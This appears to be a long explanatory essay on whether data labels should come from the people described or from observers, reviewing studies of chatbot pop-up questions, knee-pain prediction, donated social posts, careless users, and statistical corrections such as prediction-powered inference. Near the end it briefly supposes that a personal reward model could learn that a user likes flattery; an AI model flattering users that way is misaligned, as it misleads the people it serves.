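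The untrained raters were 94 adults in the United States, recruited online, who read a stranger's post and the replies to it. They weren't the people seeking help, although the study's title suggests otherwise. The study therefore compares untrained observers with trained ones, and doesn't measure whether the people who wrote the posts would have noticed the endorsement or liked it. Chi and colleagues list this among the study's limitations.

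The results support using trained raters to label what a reply does, because that is a fact about the text. It is harder to determine whether the agreement was good for the writer. Chi and colleagues point out that someone who was treated unfairly may need to be told so, and they did not measure how the replies affected anyone. Neither group of raters knew what had happened between the writer and the people in the post.

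### Users with a reason to mislead

Sometimes the subject knows the truth and has good reason to hide it. Chatbot developers use safety classifiers to detect requests for help with crimes and attacks, and people who make such requests usually won't admit what they intend. Suppose 5 in every 100 people who ask how to find security flaws in an app intend to exploit them, and all 100 say they are doing research. Labels taken from their answers would be 95% accurate, and a classifier trained on them would never identify an attacker.

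Developers therefore have raters infer the user's intent. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,724 such labels for 1,275 difficult prompts. Working only from the prompt, annotators wrote a sentence describing what they thought the user was trying to achieve and judged how harmful the request was.

Their agreement on whether a prompt was safe or harmful was moderate (kappa = 0.55), and their labels matched the source dataset's for 72% of prompts. These figures would probably be higher for ordinary requests, because Ferrao and colleagues had selected prompts that another classifier was unsure about. The source dataset also marked 70% of these prompts as adversarial, which often means that the wording disguises the request.

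Training on these descriptions of intent seems to help. Of all the systems tested, the one with the highest average score on five safety benchmarks had earned a higher reward during training when its description of the user's goal matched the annotator's. But the benchmarks test whether a model correctly classifies prompts as harmful or safe, not what the people who sent them planned to do, so they can't show that the annotators had identified anyone's real intentions.

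That may not matter much for deciding whether to answer. Many people can send the same words for different reasons, and a classifier given only the words has to treat them all alike. The developer has to consider both how many of them are likely to misuse the answer and how much damage they could do. Five malicious users in a hundred might be acceptable for a question about picking locks, but one in a million could be too many for a question about making a pathogen. A "harmful" label then records a judgment about the request that the developer is entitled to make. In Coyne's terms, the annotator is standing in for the designers.

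The label becomes much more doubtful if a company uses it to accuse someone, for example by closing an account for "malicious intent". What a particular person meant to do is a first-person fact, and the annotators' guesses have never been checked against it. The user's denial can't settle the matter either. Evidence that doesn't depend on anybody's word would help, such as an attempt to use the answer in an attack.

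To measure how well raters detect hidden intentions, researchers could give volunteers either a harmless goal or a simulated harmful one, ask them to write requests that sound innocent, and compare the raters' judgments with the assigned goals. Like acted speech, these requests would be performances, and real attackers might be better or worse at hiding their aims. The test would at least show whether raters do better than they would by believing what the user says.

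Incentives can distort other self-reports too. Politicians in Brazil may declare their race with electoral quotas in mind, and an employee may tell an employer's wellbeing app that everything is fine. An observer may not be a better source, because someone who hides stress when filling in a questionnaire will probably try to hide it on a webcam as well. It may work better to remove the reason for lying, for instance by having an outside organisation collect the answers and keep them from the employer. Careless answers need a different check, because confidentiality doesn't prevent them.

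## What is gained by asking the subjects themselves?

A chatbot can question its users seconds after they type a message, while they still know what they meant. Ma and colleagues tried this on a commercial chatbot run by Echo Group. In October and November 2025, a language model picked out messages worth asking about and wrote short questions, which appeared in a pop-up. Someone who typed "How to make a blanket?" might see a question about their motive, with four answers to choose from: to relax, as a gift, for personal use or out of curiosity. Users gave 185,548 answers, about 84% of those requested.

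### Raters' guesses at users' answers

To compare users with raters, the researchers took 1,962 user answers about feelings and motives. Crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk read the recent conversation, the question and the four options, then guessed which option the user had chosen. Three language models did the same, as did 30 volunteers whom the paper calls experts and who covered only 300 of the questions. Each group made three guesses per question. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

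| Raters | Matched the user | Matched the user when all three agreed | Kappa between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 33% | 37.4% | 0.07 |
| Experts | 42–43% | 63.0% | 0.12 |
| Language models | 42–43% | 50.5% | 0.36 |

The experts' and the models' overall figures (42.76% and 42.33%) are reversed between the paper's table and its text, so it isn't clear which group did better, but a difference of less than half a point hardly matters.

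The language models agreed with each other far more than the experts did but were no more accurate. Two of the three models were versions of Meta's Llama and probably share many errors. The experts did best when they were unanimous, but that happened on only 46 questions, so their true accuracy in such cases could be anywhere from about half to three quarters. Voting didn't help much either. Based on the paper's breakdown, a majority vote of three would match the user 34% of the time for crowd workers, 41% for experts and 42% for language models.

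Much of this gap comes from the questions, which Ma and colleagues designed to gain new information. For example, nothing in "How to make a blanket?" shows whether the blanket is a gift. The results are therefore better evidence of how much a developer can learn by asking than of how badly people read emotion. Some of the misses are also barely errors. When one user asked about using coffee as a hair dye, the options for how they felt about the smell included "A bit annoyed" and "Wanting to avoid it", and plenty of people would feel both.

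The raters could have been better, too. Crowd workers spent an average of 18 seconds on each question, and the researchers doubt that all of them read the conversations. The team recruited volunteer experts through personal contacts. The language models were small open models, and current ones might guess better.

An AI also wrote the answer options, which affects the users' labels as well as the raters' guesses. The system was built to include its own prediction among the choices. A user whose real feeling wasn't listed had to pick something close, so an observer's guess limited even these self-reports. The examples in the paper have no "none of these" option, although Ma and colleagues argue that this answer is especially informative when it comes from the author.

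Ma and two of the five co-authors work for Echo Group, which offers the labelling method to researchers as a service. I expect an independent test to confirm the basic finding, because users have information that raters lack, but I am much less certain about the size of the gap.

### Do users' answers predict anything?

Users may disagree with raters because they know better, or because they click carelessly. If users had clicked at random, every group of raters would have matched their answers about 25% of the time, so at least some users were answering the question. Ma and colleagues also tested whether a person's answers were consistent enough to predict another of their answers.

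A language model predicted how a user would answer a new question, given a conversation and five other questions that the same user had answered. In one version, the five questions came with the user's own answers. In others, they came with guesses by crowd workers, experts or language models.

The users' own answers gave the best predictions with all three models tested, at 43% to 47% accuracy. Experts' guesses gave 40% to 44%, language models' guesses 40% to 43%, and crowd workers' guesses 38% to 41%. For the smallest model, the advantage over experts was only 1.5 percentage points, which was smaller than the variation between runs in the experts' result. The researchers also tried random labels, but their main results omit the accuracy for these, which would have shown how much the guesses helped.

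This is modest evidence that the users' answers carry information. It doesn't show that the answers are true, because habitual answers are predictable too. Someone who always chooses "curiosity" to get rid of the pop-up would be very easy to predict. A stronger test would compare the answers with other kinds of evidence, such as whether people who said they were ready to buy a product later bought one.

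### The advertising experiment

Ma and colleagues did have an outside measure, because the chatbot recommended products and recorded clicks. They trained the recommendation system on about 50,000 user answers before launching it. Over four weeks, users clicked on 7.5% of its recommendations, compared with 1.4% of the banner advertisements that another company supplied for eight of those days.

The improvement is about 440%, not the 537% the paper reports, because one rate is about 5.4 times the other. The stated rate of 7.52% also doesn't quite match the stated counts, since 789 clicks on 10,378 recommendations is 7.60%.

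These slips matter less than the choice of comparison. An AI wrote Echo's recommendations to fit the conversation and be helpful, while the other company chose banners by matching keywords. The two also drew on different products. Any of these differences could have produced the higher click rate, even without users' answers. To isolate the effect of the labels, Echo would have had to run the same system with raters' labels, or with none, on a random share of its users. The experiment shows that a company can build a working product around self-reports, but it doesn't show that the self-reports caused the product's success.

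### Pain that the standard grade missed

The computer scientist Emma Pierson led a study that trained a network on knee patients' reported pain. It offers much better evidence that self-reports can improve a model. According to The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis*, the standard scale for grading knee X-rays dates from the 1950s and was based only on white patients.

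The network's 61% advantage over the grade is relative. The grade accounted for 10% of the variation in patients' pain scores and the network for 16%, so most of the variation remained unexplained. The network had a larger advantage in accounting for the racial gap in pain. Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. The gap was still 9.7 points among patients with the same grade, but 6.1 points among those with the same predicted pain. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the gap and the network for 43%.

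The network's predictions still accounted for 15% of the variation in pain when the team sorted them into five levels of the same sizes as the grade's, which removed any advantage from their being finer than the grade. The predictions were also as informative about pain after the team controlled for 19 features that radiologists already score, so the network had not merely combined those features.

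The cleanest test of the labels would be to train the same network on the grades alone and see how well it predicted pain. The team did train a network on the grades to check their method, and it reproduced the grades closely. That network would presumably have predicted pain about as well as the grades do, and so missed whatever the patients' reports revealed.

The radiologists' labels were still useful. The team trained the network to predict the 19 features as well as pain, to steer it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. A developer who collects self-reports can also keep observers' labels, provided that the self-reports define the main target.

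How much of the racial gap the network accounted for also depended on whose self-reports it learned from. When the team removed all Black patients from the training data, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did. Networks trained on racially mixed groups of the same size averaged 4.9 times as much as the grade.

### Could the network have been reading something else?

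Networks can find patterns in X-rays that have nothing to do with the knee. Pierson's team used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study that took X-rays at five clinics. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024) reports that a network could identify which clinic one of these X-rays came from with over 95% accuracy. Dartmouth Health says its researchers also used the X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. If patients at one clinic reported more pain, a network could learn to recognise the clinic and appear to have found signs of pain in the knee.

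Pierson's team controlled for the clinic and for age, sex, weight and several other traits, and the predictions remained strongly related to pain, though somewhat less so. They also trained the network on four clinics and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each clinic. On average, it accounted for 13% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7%. The network couldn't have learned the look of a clinic left out of its training, so clinic shortcuts are unlikely to explain the main result.

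This test is weaker evidence that the network would work in an ordinary hospital. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a systematic review, points out that clinics in the Osteoarthritis Initiative share protocols and quality control, so data from a held-out clinic aren't truly independent. The review covers models that predict how the disease progresses, but the objection applies equally to models of pain.

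Later studies also use patients' reports as the target. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, paired more than 50,000 X-rays with patients' scores for pain and other symptoms, but their data also came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Chavoshi (2025) used a separate collection of 17,157 patients whose pain scores were recorded during clinical care within a week of the X-ray. Such data could provide the independent test that the original study lacks, if researchers compare the predictions with the standard grade.

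### Who agrees to be asked

Unlike the knee patients, people who post online have not already joined a research study, and asking for their labels changes which posts a developer gets. Bagdon, Combs and colleagues (2025), in *Donate or Create?*, compared three ways of collecting social media posts with the author's own emotion labels. Their 522 participants lived in the UK or Ireland and supplied 2,507 posts, each with text and an image.

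Participants provided posts in three ways. In the first, they remembered an event that had made them feel a given emotion, such as fear, and wrote a new post about it. In the second, they searched their accounts for a real post about such an event. In the third, they submitted their five most recent suitable posts and labelled whatever emotions the events had caused.

The recent posts came closest to what people normally share, and 79% of them were mainly about joy. Only four of the 199 were mainly about fear. At that rate, a developer who needs examples of fear would have to collect about 50 posts for each one, which is why researchers ask for particular emotions.

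One drawback of asking people to write posts expressing a given emotion is that, like acted speech, these posts make the emotion easier to recognise. Newly written posts were 26% longer than donated ones and described more intense, more typical events, such as the death of a loved one. Real posts can be much harder to interpret. One consisted of a single emoji and a picture, and only the author's explanation showed that they were happy to be spending time with their father.

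Models did about equally well whichever kind of post they were trained on, but they did much worse when tested on donated posts. A text-and-image model trained on newly written posts had an average F1 of 0.62 on other newly written posts and 0.40 on donated ones. A model trained on donated posts scored 0.60 and 0.38. Models with no training on either set also did worse on the donated posts, so those posts must be harder.

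Bagdon and colleagues recommend writing posts for training and collecting real ones for testing, which is sensible for a team with a small budget. But they had only about 800 training posts of each kind, and training on real posts might prove better with a larger collection.

The donated labels aren't perfect either. Someone who has to find a post about disgust may settle for one that was mostly about anger. Participants could tick several emotions for their recent posts, and they ticked more than one for most of the posts about anger, fear, disgust or surprise.

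More people refused to take part when asked for real posts than when asked to write new ones. Those who refused often cited privacy, and those asked for a particular emotion also said they had no suitable post. People who donated real posts were younger than those who wrote new ones (33 on average versus 38) and more likely to be students (26% versus 14%). These differences remained even though both groups received the same £4.50 for half an hour.

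Refusal can distort the results even if every answer is truthful. Suppose that, of the 1,000 posts from earlier, 300 of them by anxious authors, 20% of the anxious authors and 40% of the others agree to label their posts. The developer gets 60 labels from anxious authors and 280 from the rest. Anxious authors then account for only 18% of the labelled posts, but 30% of all posts, and a model trained on the labelled posts will tend to underestimate anxiety. Raters would have made more mistakes about individual authors, but they could have labelled all 1,000 posts.

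Ma and colleagues' comparison was even more selective. It included only the 327 of the chatbot's 22,077 users (about 1.5%) who had answered at least ten questions. It also excluded conversations on sensitive subjects such as personal health, religion and finances. That protects users, but the comparison therefore provides little evidence about the conversations in which people may have the strongest feelings and be harmed most by a wrong guess.

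Self-report isn't always worse for privacy. A chatbot company already has the user's message, so asking the user about it reveals it to nobody new, while hiring three raters shows it to three strangers.

### What the answers cost

Echo Group paid users 8 cents per answer. A crowd worker's guess cost 17 cents, and Ma and colleagues estimated the cost of an expert's at 19 cents, assuming pay of $20 an hour, though the experts were volunteers. Users cost less mainly because they were faster. They took about ten seconds, including a compulsory five-second wait, and didn't have to read the conversation because they had just taken part in it. With the usual three raters per item, crowd labels would cost about six times as much as the users' own.

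At 8 cents each, all 185,548 answers would have cost about $14,800. That excludes the chatbot, the AI that screened 928,078 messages and wrote the questions, and the work of catching cheats. A company with a popular chatbot already has most of these, but a university team with an archive of old posts has none.

Payment also attracts people who want the money. Ma and colleagues excluded several thousand users, some for hiding their location and others for sending messages just to trigger paid questions. Someone who types "How to make a blanket?" to earn 8 cents has no blanket in mind, so there is no true answer about who it is for. A paid rater can at worst put the wrong label on a real message.

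Unpaid users have less reason to cheat, but also less reason to take care.

### Careless users and unusual ones

ChatGPT sometimes shows people two responses to their own prompt and asks which they prefer. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) argue that users are the best judges of responses to their own questions, but that some will click without reading. They propose a way to identify careless users from their choices alone.

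The trick is to generate one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. Careful users should choose the stronger model's response more often than careless ones do. In Cai and Li's formula, the probability that a user chooses it is

½ + η(μ − ½),

where μ is how often people in general prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who chooses as the population does. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time and a random clicker 50%. Someone who picks it 62% of the time would have an attentiveness of about 0.5. An algorithm similar to Dawid and Skene's estimates how attentiveness varies across users, and the developer can then drop those who score lowest.

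Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. They trained one chatbot on all the choices and another on those of the most attentive 80% of users. In the four main tests, the second chatbot's responses beat the original chatbot's 1 to 6 percentage points more often than the first's did. When the two models were equally good, the method couldn't distinguish careful users from careless ones, as the formula implies.

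No real people took part, which hides the method's main weakness. A single reward model generated every simulated user's careful choices, so all the careful users had the same taste, whereas real careful users differ. Suppose the stronger model tends to write thorough answers, and someone who reads every response closely prefers short ones. If that person picks the stronger model half the time, the formula gives them an attentiveness of 0, and the developer discards their choices.

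That would undo much of the benefit of asking users, because the filter is most likely to remove users who differ from the majority, and those are the users whose preferences raters and AI judges are worst at guessing. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their average preferences differ, which would help if people in the same group had similar tastes.

A developer could also test whether users are paying attention by occasionally pairing a normal response with one that answers an unrelated question. This test depends less on taste, because hardly anyone who was reading would choose the second response. Users would get a few useless responses, but Cai and Li's method already gives them a weaker model's answer in every comparison.

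Cai and Li also raise the possibility of awarding credit points or badges for attentive feedback. If the company measured attentiveness with their formula, users could earn more points by choosing what they guessed most people would like instead of what they liked themselves.

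## What can be corrected when most subjects cannot be asked?

A developer with a million old posts may be able to reach only 200 of the authors. Once those authors answer, their posts have both a self-report label and an observer label, and together form a *validation sample*. The sample shows how often raters are wrong, so the developer can correct statistics based on their labels, such as the share of authors who were anxious. It helps much less with correcting the label on any single post.

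### Correcting a total

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction for disease screening in 1978, and researchers now apply it to AI judges. It requires the raters' sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is here the share of anxious authors whom raters flag. Specificity is the share of other authors whom raters leave unflagged. In the example of the 1,000 posts, these are 50% and 90%.

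*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation. If θ is the true share of anxious authors, the share of posts that raters flag is

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

The first term counts the correct flags and the second counts the false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Raters flagged 22% of the posts, so the formula returns (0.22 − 0.10) ÷ (0.50 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30, the correct share of anxious authors. But the developer still doesn't know which of the 780 unflagged posts came from the 150 anxious authors raters missed. A charity could use the corrected total to decide how many counsellors to hire, but not which authors they should contact.

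The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well raters separate anxious authors from calm ones. It is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who flags both groups equally often. Here it is 0.40, so an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged posts becomes an error of 2.5 points in the estimate. This magnification grows as J approaches 0, so the formula is useless with very poor raters.

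*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of known defects in chatbots that carry out transactions, and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. The paper argues that a flag rate near zero is uninformative when a judge's sensitivity is this low. This goes slightly too far, because a wellbeing monitor with an independent one-in-five chance of noticing each distressed employee would almost certainly flag someone in a company with 50 distressed employees. The argument does hold if the monitor can't detect some kinds of distress at all, because it could then flag nobody however common those kinds were.

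### Error rates from another group

The formula can give wrong estimates if a developer measures raters' error rates in one group and reuses them for a group where the rates differ. Suppose that 30% of authors in the second group are anxious, as in the first, but raters catch only 30% of them. Raters still wrongly flag 10% of the rest, so they flag 16% of all posts. With the old error rates, the formula gives (0.16 − 0.10) ÷ 0.40, or 15%, which is half the true figure.

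The two groups are equally anxious, but the raw labels show a gap of 6 points between them (22% against 16%), and the "corrected" figures show a gap of 15 points (30% against 15%). The correction has therefore made the false difference two and a half times as large.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure in real data. AI judges graded two models' answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' grades with the same error rates put it 33.0 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the 95% interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points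 ahead.

Researchers sometimes have to reuse error rates they cannot check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, then corrected the totals using the judge's sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 97%. The sample behind those figures contained no pairs of comments from two human reviewers. The paper calls it a plausible but untested assumption that the same error rates apply to such pairs.

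Error rates can also vary by place. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used software to infer the race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters from their names and addresses, then compared the results with the race the voters had reported. The paper reports 73.9% accuracy for Black voters, but this is the share of voters labelled Black who had described themselves as Black. The software labelled only 65% of self-described Black voters as Black, and 32% as White.

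The researchers then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters' with self-reported race, and $3.42 higher with inferred race. For Asian voters, the gap shrank from $2.04 to $1.77.

Mislabelling mixes the groups, which by itself would have cut the Black–White gap to $1.71. But the software also tends to assign people to whichever group is most common where they live, so its errors are related to local premiums. Applying one set of error rates to the whole state would correct only for the mixing, and so would widen an estimated gap that was already too large.

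It is safer to measure error rates on a random sample of the material in question. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns against using a convenient validation set, because raters may make more mistakes on the kinds of content that most affect the final figure.

### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers with a random validation sample can also avoid estimating sensitivity and specificity at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average of the cheap labels over the whole collection, then subtract their average error in the validation sample:

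estimate = average cheap label − average of (cheap label − self-report).

In the example, raters wrongly flagged 7% of all posts and missed 15%. Their labels are therefore 8 points too low on average, and adding 8 points to their 22% gives a corrected estimate of 30%. The labels being corrected can come from raters or from any AI model, however inaccurate. But the sample used for the correction must come from the same population as the rest of the collection, and the model must not have been trained on that sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that reusing the sample for training makes errors look too small and the confidence interval too narrow.

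Inaccurate rater labels don't bias the estimate, but they add little information to the self-reports. *PPI++* (2023) adjusts the weight given to these labels so that the estimate is essentially never worse than one based on the self-reports alone. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for the 30% estimate, assuming 200 self-reports and raters' labels for a very large collection of posts like the 1,000.

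| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Average of the self-reports alone | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.7 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | ±12.9 points |

Even a million raters' labels are therefore worth only about 50 extra self-reports. With PPI++ and a very large collection of cheap labels, the fraction of self-reports saved equals the square of the correlation between the cheap labels and the self-reports. In the example, the correlation is 0.44, which saves about 20%. GPT-5's predictions of service workers' own valence ratings had a correlation of 0.67, which would save about 45%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software to calculate how many trusted labels a study needs. When the cheap labels are uninformative, its formulas give the same answer as ordinary sample-size formulas.

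The sensitivity and specificity formula does worst in the table, but it is more accurate than prediction-powered inference under one kind of refusal. In the earlier case, where 20% of the anxious authors and 40% of the others agree to label their posts, prediction-powered inference returns 23%. The sensitivity and specificity formula still returns 30%, provided that the anxious authors who reply write like those who don't, because it measures raters' success separately among anxious and calm authors. Comparing how often raters flagged posts would reveal a problem in this case, since they flagged 22% of all posts but only 17% of those whose authors replied.

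Neither method can correct a comparison when the raters are bad enough. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, a value outside its 95% interval.

### Design-based supervised learning

A researcher may want to know more than a total, such as whether people who post late at night are more often anxious. Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, gives every post a corrected value for use in this kind of analysis. If the researcher didn't ask the author, the value is a prediction based on the cheap label and other information. If the researcher did ask, it is

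prediction + (self-report − prediction) ÷ probability of asking.

Suppose the researcher asks one author in five, and the prediction for a post is 0.2. If its author reports being anxious, the post's value is 0.2 + (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.2, or 4.2. This value is meaningless for the individual author, but it makes the average correct because that author also represents four similar authors the researcher didn't ask. The 2023 paper lists among its limitations that the method can't classify individual posts.

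Every author must have a known, nonzero chance of being asked. Asking a larger share of the authors whose raters disagreed can be efficient, but the researcher must also ask some whose raters were unanimous. The raters agree on all 1,000 posts, so a researcher who followed up only on disagreements would never find a mistake. Refusals are a problem here too, because researchers can't control which of the authors they ask will answer.

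*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the method to projects in which people check a sample of the automated labels and an expert settles some of those cases. In simulations and a test partly based on real Wikipedia comments, using both kinds of human label reduced error by 10% to 17% compared with using expert labels alone. Chew and Williams define the truth in subjective tasks as the label the expert procedure would assign. For anxiety, the people who wrote the texts would have to take the expert's place. Otherwise, the method produces an accurate estimate of what an expert would say about them.

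### Bounds without a validation sample

Sometimes no dataset contains both labels. US lenders generally can't collect the race of people applying for a car loan, but they know where applicants live, and the census publishes the racial make-up of each area. Suppose half of the applicants in an area are Black, and the lender approves half of all applications there. It could have approved every Black applicant or none. If 90% of the applicants are Black and the lender still approves half of all applications, it approved between 44% and 56% of the Black applicants.

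Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, show how to calculate the smallest and largest gaps between groups that are consistent with the available data. They tested this on 14,903 mortgage applications with self-reported race by hiding race and using county, income or both instead. The ranges they calculated for the gap in approval rates between each race and the rest always contained the true gap, but were too wide to rule out zero.

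A second test used data on patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner. Genetic information predicted both race and the right dose well, so the ranges were narrower. These ranges showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, a dosing algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others.

An auditor who reports only the average of the possible values, instead of their range, could easily find a gap where none exists. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, simulated 25,000 audits with three yes-or-no variables, and the bounds contained the true value every time. They also averaged the possible values in each audit and called the result a reasonably accurate approximation in most cases. For the difference in approval rates, these averages were 0.2 points too low overall, but they varied around the truth with a standard deviation of about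 15 points.

Bounds for emotion can be just as wide. If an anonymous survey finds that 30% of a site's authors are anxious and raters flag 22% of their posts as anxious, with one post per author, the flagged authors could all be anxious or all be calm. Without information linking the survey answers to the raters' labels, we can't tell from the two totals whether the raters are accurate.

### Training with a few self-reports

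A model that has to score new posts needs more than corrected statistics. One option is to train the model on plentiful observer labels, then fine-tune it on a small number of self-reports. In the 1,000-post example, 200 self-reports would be enough for a rough recalibration.

The model could also learn a cue that raters had overlooked, but only if the cue is common enough. Requests for reassurance would appear in about 24 of the 200 posts, 20 of them by anxious authors, which is a clear pattern. A habit found in one post in a hundred would appear in about two of the 200, so any apparent link to anxiety could easily be a coincidence.

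The self-reports need to come from the setting where the developer will use the model. When El-Tawil and colleagues fine-tuned speech models on actors' self-reports, their audio model got much worse at predicting how ordinary speakers felt.

Even a large number of self-reports may not help much. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) used posts from Vent, a social network where writers label their own emotions. With the emotions grouped into broader categories, a model trained on these labels matched them with an F1 of 0.395, compared with 0.383 for human readers. The model matched the readers' labels better, with an F1 of 0.467, even though it was trained only on the writers' labels. This may be because the posts showed how people usually express an emotion better than what each writer felt, but careless labelling by the writers could have had the same effect.

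Newer models sometimes identify authors' emotions clearly better than readers do. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) studied social media posts with text and images. A model identified authors' surprise with an F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.34 for a majority vote of readers, but the results varied by emotion.

Joint modelling trains one model on both kinds of label. A shared part of the model processes the post and feeds two outputs, one that predicts the author's report and one that predicts the raters' label. Posts without a self-report still train the shared part, and the self-reports train the first output. The difference between the outputs could be useful, because a post that scores 20% for "looks anxious" and 70% for "reports being anxious" probably contains something that raters overlook.

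Joint modelling may not work well in practice. El-Tawil and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the two kinds of label diverged and were hard to reconcile. WRIME, a Japanese dataset described in *Performance Evaluation of Emotion Classification in Japanese Using RoBERTa and DeBERTa* (2025), would be a good place to test it further. The version used there has 43,000 posts, each rated for eight emotions by its writer and several readers. Researchers could hide most of the writers' ratings and see how few a joint model needs.

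### Declining to guess

A model can abstain when the material contains little evidence about the subject, but one trained on raters' labels may abstain in the wrong places. In the 1,000-post example, the raters never disagree, so the model would have full confidence in every label. After recalibration on self-reports, a model that answers only when its confidence is at least 75% would label the 780 unflagged posts "not anxious", with about 81% accuracy, and abstain on the other 220, where its confidence is only 68%. It would never label anyone anxious, which is reasonable if the posts contain no better evidence.

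*GCUL* (Fan, Zhang and Chen, 2026) looks for groups of texts that a model finds hard to tell apart and trains the model to treat them as uncertain. This could work well for ambiguous wording. But if the labels come from raters, it won't find posts that mislead every reader in the same way.

Guarantees for such systems also need careful reading. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) presents a system that predicts emotions in conversation and can decline to answer, with a guaranteed limit on its average loss. According to the paper, the limit does not apply to the error rate among the predictions the system makes. If abstentions count as zero error, a system that answers 10 times in 100 and is wrong 5 times has an average error of 5%, even though half its answers are wrong. The limit also depends on whose labels the developer used to set it, so a limit set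 with raters' labels is a limit on disagreement with raters.

### Asking users what they want

Developers can correct preference data in much the same way. Fiedler notes that when an AI does the judging, a response's win rate has the same kind of bias as an accuracy score. In the kettle example, comparisons by a random sample of 200 users would reveal most of the 35-point difference between raters and users, and correcting for it would make the reward model favour brief answers.

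The corrected reward model would still fail nearly all of the 30% of users who want a full guide. But a chatbot can ask a clarifying question, such as "Do you want the quick version or every step?" If everyone answered accurately, all users could get the kind of response they wanted, instead of about 70%. The user's reply would also help raters who later judged the conversation by giving them a cue that the original prompt lacked.

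Questions take time, so a chatbot shouldn't always ask. Suppose the wrong kind of answer wastes a minute and a question takes ten seconds. If 30% of users want the less common answer, guessing wastes 18 seconds on average, so asking is better. If only 10% want it, guessing wastes 6 seconds, and the chatbot should just answer. Raters may undervalue clarifying questions if they compare a question with a complete answer and never see what happens next.

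Some evidence suggests that users will cooperate. Echo Group's chatbot users answered about 84% of its questions, but the company paid them 8 cents a time. Asking doesn't remove all the guesswork. MyScholarQA had users approve a plan before it wrote a report, and they still complained that some reports were vague or ignored part of the plan.

Remembering a user's earlier choices would save repeating the question. A user-specific reward model can add a personal term to the common score:

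r_u(x, y) = r(x, y) + w_u × d(y),

where d(y) measures how detailed the response is and w_u is user u's taste for detail. The developer learns r from everyone and w_u from that user's choices, keeping w_u close to zero until there is enough evidence.

A few choices can be enough to infer a user's taste if it is stable. Suppose 30% of users generally like detail, and everyone chooses their preferred kind of answer 80% of the time. After a user chooses a detailed answer once, the probability that they like detail rises to 63%, and after three such choices in a row it is 96%. But someone who wants two sentences about a kettle may want ten pages about a tax bill, and then their choices on one topic do little to predict their choices on the other.

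Results with real people are modest so far. In the PERSONAJUDGE experiment, an AI judge that saw people's earlier choices did not do significantly better than guessing their usual answer. A personal reward model could also learn that its user likes flattery, so it needs the same safeguards as any system trained on users' immediate approval, such as asking users again later.

### Calling the label what it is

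The easiest correction, which needs no self-reports, is to name the label for what it records. A column called "sadness" could become "readers thought the author was sad", and a model's output could read "most readers would find this post sad". A company that advertises "92% accurate at detecting anxiety" could instead say that its model matches raters' judgments on 92% of posts.

The description should be in the column name and the product itself, because people don't always read the documentation. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 200 datasets, gives the example of German Credit, one of the most popular. Many studies have used it to test whether algorithms treat men and women fairly, although existing documentation shows that people's sex cannot be reliably recovered from the data.

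An audit should also state how it got its group labels and how many are missing. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that missing labels can change both the disparities an audit measures and the remedy it recommends. If the raters' error rates are poor or differ between groups, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

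Accurate label names make it clear when a product needs evidence that its developer doesn't have, though they don't make a model better at recognising anxious people. A counselling service that wants to know how its clients feel would have little reason to buy a system described as predicting how strangers would read their messages, unless the seller had also compared the system's output with what clients said they felt.
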